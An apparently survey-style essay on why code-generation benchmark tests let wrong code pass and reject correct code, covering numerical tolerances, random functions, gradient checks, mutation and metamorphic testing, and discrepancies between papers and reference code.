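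A stricter tolerance has drawbacks too. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored seven models at two tolerances, counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. On the 100 single-operation problems, tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ cut GPT-5.5's score from 99% to 83% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 95% to 71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 83%, which moved it from sixth place to a tie for first. Opus 4.7 led Opus 4.8 by 95% to 77% at the looser tolerance but trailed it by 71% to 75% at the stricter one.

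Zhang and colleagues think the stricter setting rejects valid kernels, because a kernel that sums a million numbers in a different order from PyTorch can easily produce a result that differs by more than 10⁻⁴. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores alone how many of the rejected kernels were valid. Either way, a ranking that reverses when the tolerance changes is weak evidence about which model writes better code.

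Tightening the tolerance catches more faults. KernelBench-Verified combines a tolerance of 10⁻³ with four sets of inputs, and Du and colleagues found that this combination caught 8.5 percentage points more of the planted faults than the original check. The tighter tolerance accounted for 4.5 points and the inputs for 4.0.

### Better ways to set a tolerance

Sometimes the reference is the less accurate program. Shi gives an example from the gradient of RMSNorm, a function that rescales a list of numbers by their typical size. The true value was about 0.00146491. A kernel from Liger-Kernel, an open-source library, returned 0.00146484, while PyTorch's bfloat16 version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. A test that treats PyTorch's answer as correct would fail the more accurate kernel. Largely because of cases like this, tests using PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of the runs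 of correct Liger kernels in Shi's study.

When a test rejects correct code, developers often loosen it. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers had loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. One test in vLLM, a library for running language models, had reached atol = rtol = 0.5, and it missed a bug that corrupted outputs. (The test also checked only a small part of the output, so the tolerance wasn't the only problem.)

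A more careful method is to measure how much the output of correct code varies. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, ran correct kernels many times against a 64-bit reference, took the 95th percentile of each kernel's largest errors and multiplied it by 1.5. The resulting tolerances were up to 2,184 times tighter than the hand-picked ones. They flagged 82.4% of the 2,467 test cases run on buggy kernels, up from 73.2%, but also rejected 20 of the 1,882 cases run on correct kernels. The hand-picked tolerances had rejected none of those.

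This works only if later inputs resemble the ones used for calibration. When Shi applied Sarkar's rule to other libraries, with PyTorch's output as the reference, the rule rejected 31% to 41% of later correct runs. The size of the error in correct code depends heavily on the input. For the RMSNorm gradient, correct programs needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on lists of numbers close to zero, where the function divides by a very small number and magnifies rounding errors.

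Shi calculates a separate tolerance for each output number. The tester writes the reference as a short program and marks where the kernel may round and in which format. Shi's tool runs this program in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks how much rounding error could have built up in each value. On one GPU, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and rejected none of 33,960 runs of correct code. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how rounding errors behave, and the tool returns no verdict on some unusual inputs.

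For most masked segments, that is probably more work than necessary. Where the code allows it, a builder can run both versions in 64-bit arithmetic, where a single rounding error is around 10⁻¹⁶, and set rtol to 10⁻⁷ with an atol suited to the outputs. These settings easily tolerate rounding differences from reordered sums and still expose the variance bug on datasets of fewer than ten million points. This won't work for code that needs a particular low-precision format.

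Testing small pieces also helps. *MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a system in which several agents write kernels, reports that in tests on chains of bfloat16 operations, every fixed tolerance either rejected correct outputs or missed planted bugs. Later steps in a chain can also reduce an error from an earlier one, making it harder to detect. Testing one masked function on its own avoids some of these problems.

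Some checks need no tolerance. A tester can feed in an infinity or a "not a number" value and see whether it carries through to the output, run the code twice and compare the answers, or change the size of the input. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), a collection of kernels had already passed a looser test, but 39.5% of them failed checks of this kind.

### Functions that use random numbers

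A tolerance doesn't help when a function is supposed to return something different each time. Many methods add random noise, drop random units from a network or sample words from a model. Programmers usually make such code repeatable by setting a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of "random" numbers the computer produces. But two correct programs can use the same sequence differently. Suppose a function adds noise to two values, x and y, and the sequence starts with 0.3 and −1.2. If the reference draws the noise for x first and the candidate draws it for y first, x gets 0.3 in the reference and −1.2 in the candidate. The outputs then differ even though both programs sample from the right distribution.

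One remedy is to remove the randomness, as Xiang and colleagues did for SciReplicate-Bench, so that an ordinary equivalence test works. A builder can often do this by generating the noise outside the function and passing it in as an input. But the test then doesn't check whether the candidate generates the noise correctly, which is a serious gap if the paper's contribution is a new way of sampling.

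Yan and colleagues instead wrote a separate checker for each LMR-Bench task. For optimization tasks, the checker measures the numerical difference between the outputs. For tasks that involve prompting a language model, it uses BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, and accepts anything above a threshold. This allows harmless changes of wording, but similarity is a weak proxy for correctness. For example, "The treatment worked" and "the treatment never worked" share most of their words and would probably score as quite similar.

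The remaining option is to test the distribution. Suppose the method should drop each unit with probability 0.3. The tester runs the candidate for 10,000 draws and counts how often it drops one. A correct program won't get exactly 3,000, and the standard error of the observed share is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0046.

If the test accepts anything within three standard errors, from about 0.286 to 0.314, a correct program fails about 0.3% of the time. With a limit of two standard errors, it fails about 5% of the time. If a benchmark requires a program to pass ten independent tests with this tighter limit, a correct program fails at least one of them about 37% of the time.

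The wider limit lets small errors through. A candidate that drops units with probability 0.31 would still pass about 79% of the time. With 100,000 draws it would almost always fail, so a tester who can run more draws doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of mistake. If the tester has to estimate the true probability by running the reference for the same number of draws, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large.

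A candidate can match one probability and still produce the wrong distribution. If the method drops each unit independently with probability 0.3, a candidate that always drops exactly three units out of every ten will have the right drop rate but won't be making independent decisions. To catch this, the tester also has to check how much the count varies from one group of ten to the next.

### Comparing gradients

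Two functions can return the same outputs and still train a model differently. Training depends on the *gradient*, which is how fast the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. Some methods compare a model's prediction with a target that the same model produced, and treat the target as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter w, a prediction of 3w and a target of w. The loss is (3w − w)², which is 4 when w = 1. With the target held fixed, the gradient there is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. If the candidate code doesn't hold the target fixed, the gradient is 2 × 2 × (3 − 1) = 8. Both versions compute the same loss for every value of w, so a test that compares only losses can't catch this mistake, whatever its inputs or tolerance.

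In most PyTorch code, the library computes gradients automatically, so an error in a function's formula usually affects both its outputs and its gradients. GPU kernels often have separate, hand-written gradient code. Shi reproduced a bug from Unsloth, a library for training language models, in which the gradient code for RMSNorm failed on certain memory layouts, and comparing the function's ordinary outputs would not have revealed it.

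Gradients also contain much more information than a single averaged loss. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, had written a loss function that used the row's label where it needed the column's. The function averages over about a billion entries, and on random data its result was nearly equal to the correct average, so it passed the test. But about half of its gradients would have had the wrong sign.

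Even so, a careless gradient test would have passed it. Because the loss is an average, each gradient is only about 10⁻⁹, and a sign error changes it by about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This change is smaller than the default atol in both PyTorch's float32 comparisons and NumPy's `allclose`. The tester would need to set atol to zero or compare the gradients of the sum instead of the average. Comparing the loss itself also helps, because adding a constant to a loss leaves its gradient unchanged.

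A tester can then let each version update the model's parameters once and compare the results, which also tests the learning rate and the rest of the update rule. It is better to compare the changes in the parameters than the parameters themselves, because one step may move a parameter by less than the tolerance. Adam, a very common update rule, scales each step by the size of recent gradients, so in the example above its first step would be practically the same for gradients of 12 and 8. Plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, would show the difference. Running for many steps is less useful, because small rounding differences can build up until two correct programs no longer match.

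## How can wrong code pass?

A loose tolerance can let wrong code pass, but wrong code can also match the reference exactly on every input the test uses. Suppose a paper's method averages the loss over the batch, the group of examples a model trains on in one step. The reference does this, but the candidate adds the losses instead. For a batch of four examples with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the reference returns 0.5 and the candidate returns 2.0. If the test uses only batches of one, the sum equals the average and the candidate passes.

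With B examples in the batch, the candidate's output is B times too large. Tests that use only one example can't catch the bug, however strict the tolerance. One test with four examples catches it, unless all four losses are zero. In training with a batch size of 4, the gradient would be four times too large, which in plain gradient descent has the same effect as a learning rate four times too high.

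### What a test needs to catch a fault

*ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023), citing a textbook by Ammann and Offutt, lists four conditions for a test to expose a fault. The test must run the faulty line, the line must produce a wrong intermediate result, the error must last until the program finishes, and the tester must look at the part of the result that is wrong. Wrong code passes if no test meets all four conditions.

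Often the tests never run the faulty line, for example when no test of the Huber loss includes an error larger than 1. GPU kernels usually split an array into blocks of a fixed size, and some of their code runs only when a partial block is left over. KernelBench's array sizes leave no partial blocks, according to Du and colleagues. That is one reason its check missed 22.9% of the boundary faults they planted, such as a loop that stops one step early. It missed a much smaller share of the arithmetic faults. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a submission defined its own GPU code but never called it. The main function used only PyTorch's built-in layers, so a passing test gave no information about the new code.

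An error can also leave the output unchanged on every test input. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. A ReLU, a common neural network step that replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't change these inputs, so a kernel that omits the ReLU passes no matter how many inputs the test draws.

HumanEval's tests had a similar gap. One problem is to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted them and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. Small numbers often come out of a set in order anyway, and the solution passed every original test. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* exposed the mistake by using [6, 8, 1] for both lists.

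Spotting a weak test of scientific code can take expert knowledge. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited SciCode, a benchmark of research problems from mathematics and the natural sciences. One of its tests covered the Lanczos method, which builds a series of perpendicular vectors from a matrix and a starting vector. The test required six vectors, but the matrix and starting vector had a symmetry that allowed only four independent ones, so the method broke down before completing all the steps the test was supposed to check. Hu and colleagues replaced the starting vector with an asymmetric one.

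An error can disappear before the program finishes. Du and colleagues planted faults in 48 complete neural networks and compared only the final outputs. This check missed 90% of the faults in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, but only 11% in ResNet-18, which has many normalization steps and branches. Some of the planted changes may have been harmless, so the real miss rates could be lower. A benchmark that tests the masked function directly gives an error less chance to disappear.

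Finally, the test may not compare the quantity that is wrong. In the *KernelMutate* study, Li and colleagues describe a ReLU that returns the right answer but overwrites its input, which the reference leaves unchanged. A test that compares only the returned values passes this candidate, and the error appears later, when another part of the program uses the altered input. To catch it, the tester must use an input with negative numbers and check that the input is unchanged after the call. Similarly, when a function returns several values, such as a loss and an accuracy, a test that compares only the loss can miss an error in the accuracy. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) uses planted faults to find out which fields of a returned object each evaluation method reads.

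### How many inputs are enough?

If a bug shows on a share q of inputs, and a test uses n inputs drawn independently, the chance that all of them miss the bug is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

A bug that shows on 5% of inputs has an 86% chance of going undetected with three test inputs, about as many as LMR-Bench uses per task, and a 60% chance with ten, as in SciReplicate-Bench and GeoCodeBench. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 inputs, or 299 if the bug shows on only 1% of inputs. In general, if a bug shows on a small fraction q of inputs, a tester needs about 3/q inputs to have a 95% chance of catching it.

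We can also use the formula to limit how often code that passes could be wrong. If a candidate passes on three independent inputs, we can be 95% confident only that it is wrong on less than 63% of inputs. After ten passes, the limit falls to 26%.

But test inputs are rarely independent. One person or one language model often writes all the tests for a function, and can easily copy the first test and change a few numbers. Inputs from a single dataset tend to share the same format and typical size. If all ten inputs use the same setting, such as batch size, and only 5% of the possible settings expose the bug, the chance of missing it is 95%, compared with 60% for independent inputs. Adding more inputs with that setting doesn't help.

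The share q also depends on how the tester picks inputs. For the candidate that adds instead of averaging, q is 0 on single examples and close to 1 on batches of four.

### Choosing inputs on purpose

A tester who knows where code tends to break can choose inputs with a high q. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted a bug in a softmax kernel that shows why. The kernel processes each row in blocks and should fill any unused places in a block with minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total because e^(−∞) is 0. The faulty version fills them with 0, so each one adds e⁰, or 1. If a row has three zeros and the block has four places, each share should be 1/3, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4.

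A row of 256 entries leaves no unused places in this kernel, so the answer is right. The bug appeared on none of the ten inputs with regular sizes and on six of the ten with awkward sizes. If 60% is the true rate for awkward sizes, a test with three such inputs would miss the bug only about 6% of the time, while a test with only regular sizes would never catch it, no matter how many inputs it used. Sarkar wrote the bugs himself, so the experiment shows which errors a test can miss, but not how often models make them.

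*AutoKernel* (2026), a system in which an agent optimizes kernels, tests a list of such inputs, including sizes such as 1023 and 4097, softmax rows filled with large identical values, and normalization of data with almost no variance. Random generation can also help if it varies more than the numbers in an array. In *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026), a benchmark built on a library for arrays that are mostly zeros, the existing tests also vary the arrays' shapes, storage formats and share of zeros.

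Du and colleagues measured how many more faults tests can catch when their inputs are chosen carefully. KernelBench's five random inputs caught 83.1% of the planted faults that some valid input could expose. Two inputs per problem, chosen using the record of which input caught which fault, caught 98.0%. That comparison favours the chosen inputs, because Du and colleagues used the same faults to choose the inputs and to score them. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and scored them on the other half, two inputs per problem still caught 94.8%.

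For many problems, the best pair of test inputs was one ordinary random input and one targeted input. Tests with unusual inputs can miss simple mistakes. If an array is mostly zeros, for example, code that reads the wrong entry will usually find another zero.

Language models can find good inputs too, especially when told what to look for. Du and colleagues asked a model to write inputs that would catch 1,154 faults the random inputs had missed. When they told it only that tests may miss subtle bugs, its inputs caught 42.9% of the faults. When they described safe input ranges and common types of fault, its inputs caught 61.0%, although it also had more attempts. The figure was lower, 57.3%, when they showed the model some of the actual faults, apparently because it wrote inputs too specific to those examples.

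### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by breaking the code on purpose. The tester first confirms that the reference passes the tests. A program then makes many copies of the reference, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign. The tester runs the tests on every mutant and counts a mutant as caught if at least one test fails. The share of mutants caught is the *mutation score*. Each mutant that isn't caught contains an error that a candidate could also contain and still pass.

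Here are two tests and four mutants of the Huber loss. One test uses the errors 0.2 and 0.6, and the other uses a single error of 3.

| Change to the reference | Output for 0.2 and 0.6 (correct: 0.10) | Output for 3 (correct: 2.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1/2 instead of subtracting it for large errors | 0.10 | **3.5** | Caught |
| Add the losses instead of averaging them | **0.20** | 2.5 | Caught |
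| Leave out the absolute value for large errors | 0.10 | 2.5 | Missed |
| Use the large-error formula at exactly 1 and −1 as well | 0.10 | 2.5 | Missed |

The mutant without the absolute value is a real bug. For an error of −3 it returns −3.5 instead of 2.5, so a test with a large negative error would catch it. But no test can catch the last mutant. Both formulas give 1/2 at 1 and −1, so this mutant behaves exactly like the reference on every input. Testers call it an *equivalent mutant*. The two tests have a mutation score of 50% if we count it and 67% if we leave it out.

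The main difficulty with the method is equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same. Du and colleagues therefore counted a mutant only if they found a valid input on which it failed. They started with 10,303 mutants of kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. About 2,050 didn't compile, duplicated another mutant or matched the original, and for another 869 they found no valid input that revealed a fault. Of the remaining 7,384, KernelBench's own inputs missed 1,248, or 16.9%. Some of the 869 may be real faults that are hard to trigger. If all of them were, the miss rate would be 25.7%.

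A high mutation score also doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch the mistakes models make. A model that misreads a paper may write a clean implementation of the wrong formula, which could differ from the reference in many places at once. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to produce more realistic errors. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a reported problem in a real software project and the project's tests check the repair. They had GPT-5 write plausible but wrong repairs, then generated new tests to catch the ones that had passed the existing tests.

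Running more of the code does not always expose wrong repairs, because a test can run a line without checking the behaviour that the line affects (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). Yu and colleagues also counted the tasks in which new tests rejected at least one agent-written repair that had previously passed. A first set of generated tests did so in 190 tasks. Adding tests for relevant lines that no test had run raised the number only to 198, but adding tests aimed at the wrong repairs raised it to 251.

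Researchers can use the same idea on their own projects. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) advises them to break working code deliberately and confirm that a test fails, particularly when one agent wrote both the code and the tests. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) makes changes that affect experimental choices to see whether a project's checks would catch one that could alter a research result.

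### Metamorphic tests

A *metamorphic test* runs the candidate on two related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as expected. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. For example, the average loss over a batch shouldn't depend on the order of its examples, a property called permutation invariance. The tester shuffles the batch and checks that the loss stays the same, apart from rounding. A candidate that skips the last example would usually fail, because shuffling changes which example it skips.

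The candidate that adds instead of averaging would pass, since a sum doesn't depend on order either. A different relation catches it, because putting every example into the batch twice leaves the average unchanged but doubles the sum. This works even if the only available test has a single example, which the tester can copy.

A metamorphic test is valid only if its relation holds for the method being tested. For example, a loss that depends on word order should change when someone shuffles the words, so a test that expects it to stay the same would be wrong. Like simpler property checks, metamorphic tests can also pass wrong code. A function that always returns zero passes both the shuffling test and the doubling test.

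If the reference can run on both inputs of a metamorphic test, comparing the candidate's outputs with the reference's is stricter than checking the relation between them, because a candidate that matches the reference on both inputs also satisfies any relation the reference satisfies there, up to the tolerance. Metamorphic tests are therefore most useful when a benchmark has only saved outputs, as LMR-Bench does, or when the reference itself may be wrong.

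### How often wrong code has passed

Researchers usually measure false passes by running stricter checks on code that has already passed. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* did this for HumanEval in 2023, raising the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by its own count, to 764.1. ChatGPT wrote some starting inputs, and a program altered them to make many more, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The new tests lowered nearly every score, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. A reduced set with 16.1 tests per problem was almost as effective as the full one, so most of the gain came from the choice of inputs.

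Estimates of how many wrong repairs pass SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on what counts as wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025) examined 877 passing repairs by three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests and found that 68 of the repairs (7.8%) were wrong. They then had GPT-4o mini write tests to reveal differences in behavior between a repair and the developers' own, and it found differences for 29.6% of the repairs.

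A problem description may allow more than one solution, so Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the differing repairs by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of the passing repairs were wrong, though the true figure could be much higher. *Probe to Generate* (2026) cites the 29.6% as the share of incorrect repairs, but the study did not establish that.

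Yu and colleagues found a higher rate in a larger sample. Their strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 repairs by 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. In one task, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed.

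In 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues found that some of the new tests wrongly required details specific to the developers' solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the final figures. Even with those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests rejected 1,683 repairs, or 15.2% of the original total. Wu and colleagues warn against combining rates like these into one estimate, because each study starts from a different set of programs and uses a different standard of correctness.

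Audits of GPU kernels have mostly found higher rates. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined three generated kernels for each of KernelBench's simplest tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini looked for flaws and wrote a test for each one, and the researchers checked those tests by hand. They concluded that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31% and noted that its inputs don't vary in shape or memory layout. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, KernelBench's standard check accepted 2,472 kernels, and a stricter verifier rejected 1,487 of them (60%), most of them for failing a check that needs no tolerance.

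The false-pass rate in *KernelMutate* depends heavily on what counts as a fault. Of 838 published kernels, 548 passed a test with five random inputs. In wider tests with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 136 of these (25%) failed. Another 362 failed only with 16-bit numbers, mostly because they did not accept them. Counting both groups as false passes raises the rate to 91%, but the publishers of those kernels may never have promised 16-bit support.

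There is much less evidence for research code. Hu and colleagues sorted 262 defects in SciCode by their effect. Of these, 8 were tests that were too lenient, while 192 caused the benchmark to reject correct solutions. This suggests that false failures were the bigger problem in SciCode, but the counts don't give a false-pass rate, because one lenient test can pass many wrong solutions or none. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an automated auditor that reviewed SciCode solutions, including some that had passed their tests. Some of the 20 sampled objections to passing solutions pointed to tests too weak to tell different outputs apart, but the study did not establish which objections were right.

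Nobody seems to have published a false-pass audit of ResearchCodeBench, SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-Bench or GeoCodeBench. We can't apply a rate from SWE-bench or KernelBench to them, because the tasks and tests are too different. If one in five passes were false, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved about 31 tasks on SciReplicate-Bench instead of 39, but the actual share of false passes could be much higher or lower. Mutation testing would be a practical way to start measuring that share. These benchmarks already have a working reference and tests for each task, so an auditor could plant faults in the masked segments and count how many the tests catch.

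## How can correct code fail?

A test can reject code that implements the method validly. The code may compute the right quantity in a way that gives a slightly different number, and a looser tolerance helps with this. The paper may leave out a detail that the model then has to guess, and a wrong guess can change the output by any amount. The reference implementation may also do something other than what the paper describes, so code that follows the paper fails.

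### Two ways to write cross-entropy

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the right answer. The hand-written version that Xiang and colleagues mention can differ from PyTorch's built-in version by much more than rounding error.

People who write the loss formula by hand often add a constant such as 10⁻⁸ to the probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the probability is 0.5, the constant changes the loss by about 0.00000002, which almost any tolerance allows. If the probability is 10⁻¹⁰, the loss is 23.03 without the constant and 18.41 with it.

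So whether the hand-written version passes depends on whether the tests include a very improbable right answer. Extreme inputs help expose wrong code, but valid implementations are also most likely to disagree on them.

### Details the paper leaves out

Xiang and colleagues compared the code for all 100 SciReplicate-Bench tasks with the papers' descriptions and sorted the details missing from the descriptions into four kinds. The last column of this table adds a hypothetical case of each kind in which a reasonable guess would fail the test.

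| Kind of detail | Examples from SciReplicate-Bench | A reasonable guess that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters and configurations | Thresholds, number of clusters, L1 or L2 regularization | The reference makes 10 clusters and the candidate makes 8 |
| Numerical stability techniques | Adding a small constant inside a logarithm, handling division by zero | The reference returns 0 for an empty list and the candidate returns "not a number" |
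| Implementation logic | Splitting data, applying dropout, formatting input sequences | The reference skips empty sentences and the candidate counts them as zeros in an average |
| Coding strategy | Early stopping, retrying after a failure, caching | The reference stops after 50 rounds and the candidate after 100 |

Some missing details don't matter. Leaving out caching, for instance, makes the code slower but normally doesn't change the output. A model can recover other details, such as hyperparameters, which according to Xiang and colleagues usually appear elsewhere in the paper, in the work it cites or in the repository's configuration files. For the other three kinds, the model has to rely on common practice in machine-learning programming.

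Each unstated choice makes a mismatch with the reference implementation more likely. If a function involves three such choices and a skilled programmer matches the reference on each one 70% of the time, the code matches on all three only 34% of the time. With five choices, the figure is 17%. A benchmark full of such functions would give a low score even to a programmer who made no mistakes.

### Giving models the missing details

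To see how much these gaps mattered, Xiang and colleagues added the missing and mismatched details to the prompt and reran three models with the Sci-Reproducer agents.

| Model | Tasks solved without the details | Tasks solved with the details | Net share of earlier failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 6% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 18 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 5% |

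DeepSeek-V3's gain is far too large to be chance. Nearly a third of the failures the benchmark had recorded for it went away once it had details of what the authors had done. With those details, it also solved more than the 39 tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the benchmark, had solved without them. Xiang and colleagues didn't run Claude with the details. The other models' gains of four and five tasks could be chance.

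DeepSeek-V3's 25 extra passes should not all be counted as former false failures. Some of the details were available elsewhere in the paper, so missing them was partly the model's error. The details may also have made the coding easier. The annotators found them by reading the reference, and a note about which distance measure the code uses also hints at which library function to call. With the details, the share of the references' outside library functions that DeepSeek-V3's candidates used rose from 44% to 61%.

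Xiang and colleagues go too far in concluding that missing or inconsistent descriptions largely caused the failures on the benchmark. Even when given the missing details, DeepSeek-V3 failed 53 tasks and the other two models failed 78 each. Some of those candidates probably never ran properly, since about a quarter of the outputs produced with Sci-Reproducer in the main experiment had what Xiang and colleagues count as syntax errors, mostly from misusing the repository's own code. Others may have contained real mistakes in the algorithm, or failed because of a detail the annotators had missed.

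The small gain for o3-mini fits this explanation, because the right threshold helps little if a program doesn't call the right functions. o3-mini's candidates called only 9% of the functions that the references used from other files in the repository.

### When the reference departs from its own paper

Xiang and colleagues found far fewer contradictions between paper and code than missing details. But they had excluded repositories with reported reproduction problems, so contradictions may be more common in research code generally.

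*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, drawn from 72 papers using complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce results. It distinguishes code that does something different from the paper, code with an important component that the paper doesn't mention, and code that lacks a step the paper describes. About a quarter of the discrepancies concerned the core algorithm and another quarter the loss function, which are the parts that benchmark builders tend to mask.

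In one example, a paper describes a neural network layer that turns each number f into σf + μ, where two small networks produce the scale σ and the shift μ. The reference code first passes both σ and μ through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose f is 2 and the small networks produce a scale of 3 and a shift of −1. The paper's formula gives 3 × 2 − 1 = 5, while the reference code gives about 0.95 × 2 + 0.27, or 2.17. A candidate that follows the paper would fail nearly every test at any sensible tolerance.

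Such mismatches can arise when different people write the paper and the code, when the authors simplify the text for readability, or when they change the code later without updating the paper. It is hard to say how common they are, because the 92 cases are only those that somebody noticed and reported, and a few of the repositories may be reimplementations by other people. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), which compares papers with code in bioinformatics, reports that inconsistency varied substantially between projects.

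Baumgärtner and Gurevych also left out ordinary bugs and routine constants, such as a small number added to a denominator. That makes sense for a study of scientific accuracy, but a benchmark builder has to consider both.

A builder who screens papers with a language model before masking anything would catch some bad references but miss about half. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 models, and the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. The models had particular trouble with details that a paper omits.

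### Different routes to the same distance

Different methods are harmless if their outputs match, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 could both pass GeoCodeBench's epipolar-distance task using different matrices.

Suppose two cameras photograph the same object. What appears at a point in the first photograph could be at any depth along the camera's line of sight, so its counterpart in the second photograph could be anywhere on a line called the epipolar line. The epipolar distance is how far the supposed counterpart lies from that line. If this distance is large, the two points probably don't show the same thing.

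Write p₁ and p₂ for the two points in pixels, each with a 1 added as a third coordinate. A matrix K describes the camera's focal length and image centre, and x = K⁻¹p converts pixels to *normalized coordinates*, which don't depend on the camera's resolution. The *essential matrix* E contains the rotation and the direction of movement between the cameras. If the two points match perfectly, then

x₂ᵀ E x₁ = 0.

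Replacing each x with K⁻¹p gives

p₂ᵀ (K⁻ᵀ E K⁻¹) p₁ = 0.

The matrix in brackets is the *fundamental matrix* F, which relates points in the two images as E does, but in pixel coordinates. GPT-5 used F to find the epipolar line in pixels, while DeepSeek-R1 converted the points to normalized coordinates and used E.

Li and colleagues say the two approaches are equivalent because F = K⁻ᵀEK⁻¹. But this identity shows only that both matrices describe the same line. The distance from a point to that line also depends on the units. Suppose the second camera has moved straight sideways, so matching points should be at the same height in both photographs. The focal length is 500 pixels, and the points are at heights of 50 and 52 pixels. With F, the distance is 2 pixels. With E, the heights become 0.100 and 0.104, so the distance is 0.004. If the focal length is the same in both directions, a program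 that uses E has to multiply its answer by that focal length to get pixels. *Term Project*, a set of course slides on camera geometry, converts E to F "to estimate errors in pixels". DeepSeek-R1's answer passed, so its code presumably made an equivalent conversion.

The task asks for a *symmetric* distance, which combines the distances in the two photographs. More than one formula is reasonable. Kornia, an open-source vision library, adds the squares of the two distances, which in this example gives 2² + 2² = 8. Averaging the distances gives 2. A model that chose a different formula from the reference would fail, even though its geometry was just as sound.

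### Different outputs that are both defensible

Li and colleagues describe several candidates that failed in roughly this way. One task was to write a function named `distance_to_gaussian_surface`, for a method that represents a scene as a cloud of soft ellipsoids. If the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius 2 and the point is 6 units from its centre, the reference returns 2, the distance from the centre to the surface in the direction of the point. The model's version returns 3, the Mahalanobis distance, which here is the point's distance from the centre measured in radii. A reader going by the function's name alone might expect 4, the distance from the point to the surface.

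Li and colleagues count this as the model's error because the rest of the method needs a physical length and the Mahalanobis distance has no units. That is fair if the paper or the surrounding code makes the need clear. But they also say that the model failed to infer "implicit semantics", which suggests that the definition was not stated outright, so one could instead blame the task description.

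Another task involved the direction that a surface faces at the corners of a triangular mesh. The reference added up the directions of the triangles that meet at a corner, giving larger triangles more weight, while the candidate weighted them equally. If a triangle with an area of 3 faces straight up and one with an area of 1 faces sideways, the reference's answer tilts 18 degrees from vertical and the candidate's tilts 45. Both are recognizable ways to average directions. The candidate also had a clearer fault. Unlike the reference, it didn't supply a default direction at corners where the sum was zero.

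Li and colleagues' third case is less convincing. A function had to split curves, each defined by four control points, and some of the curves were straight lines. The reference kept the control points in its standard arrangement for a line, while the model placed the two middle ones on top of the endpoints. Li and colleagues say that the resulting curve deviates from a straight line. But a curve of this type never leaves the region spanned by its control points, so if those all lie on one segment, the curve does too. The shape is the same, but points are spaced differently along it. A quarter of the way through its parameter range, the model's version has covered 16% of the segment, compared with 25% for evenly spaced control points. That could matter to later code that samples points from the curve.

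### How often tests reject correct solutions

The best-documented evidence comes from ordinary software. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* listed overly specific tests among the main weaknesses of the original SWE-bench. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

That review missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

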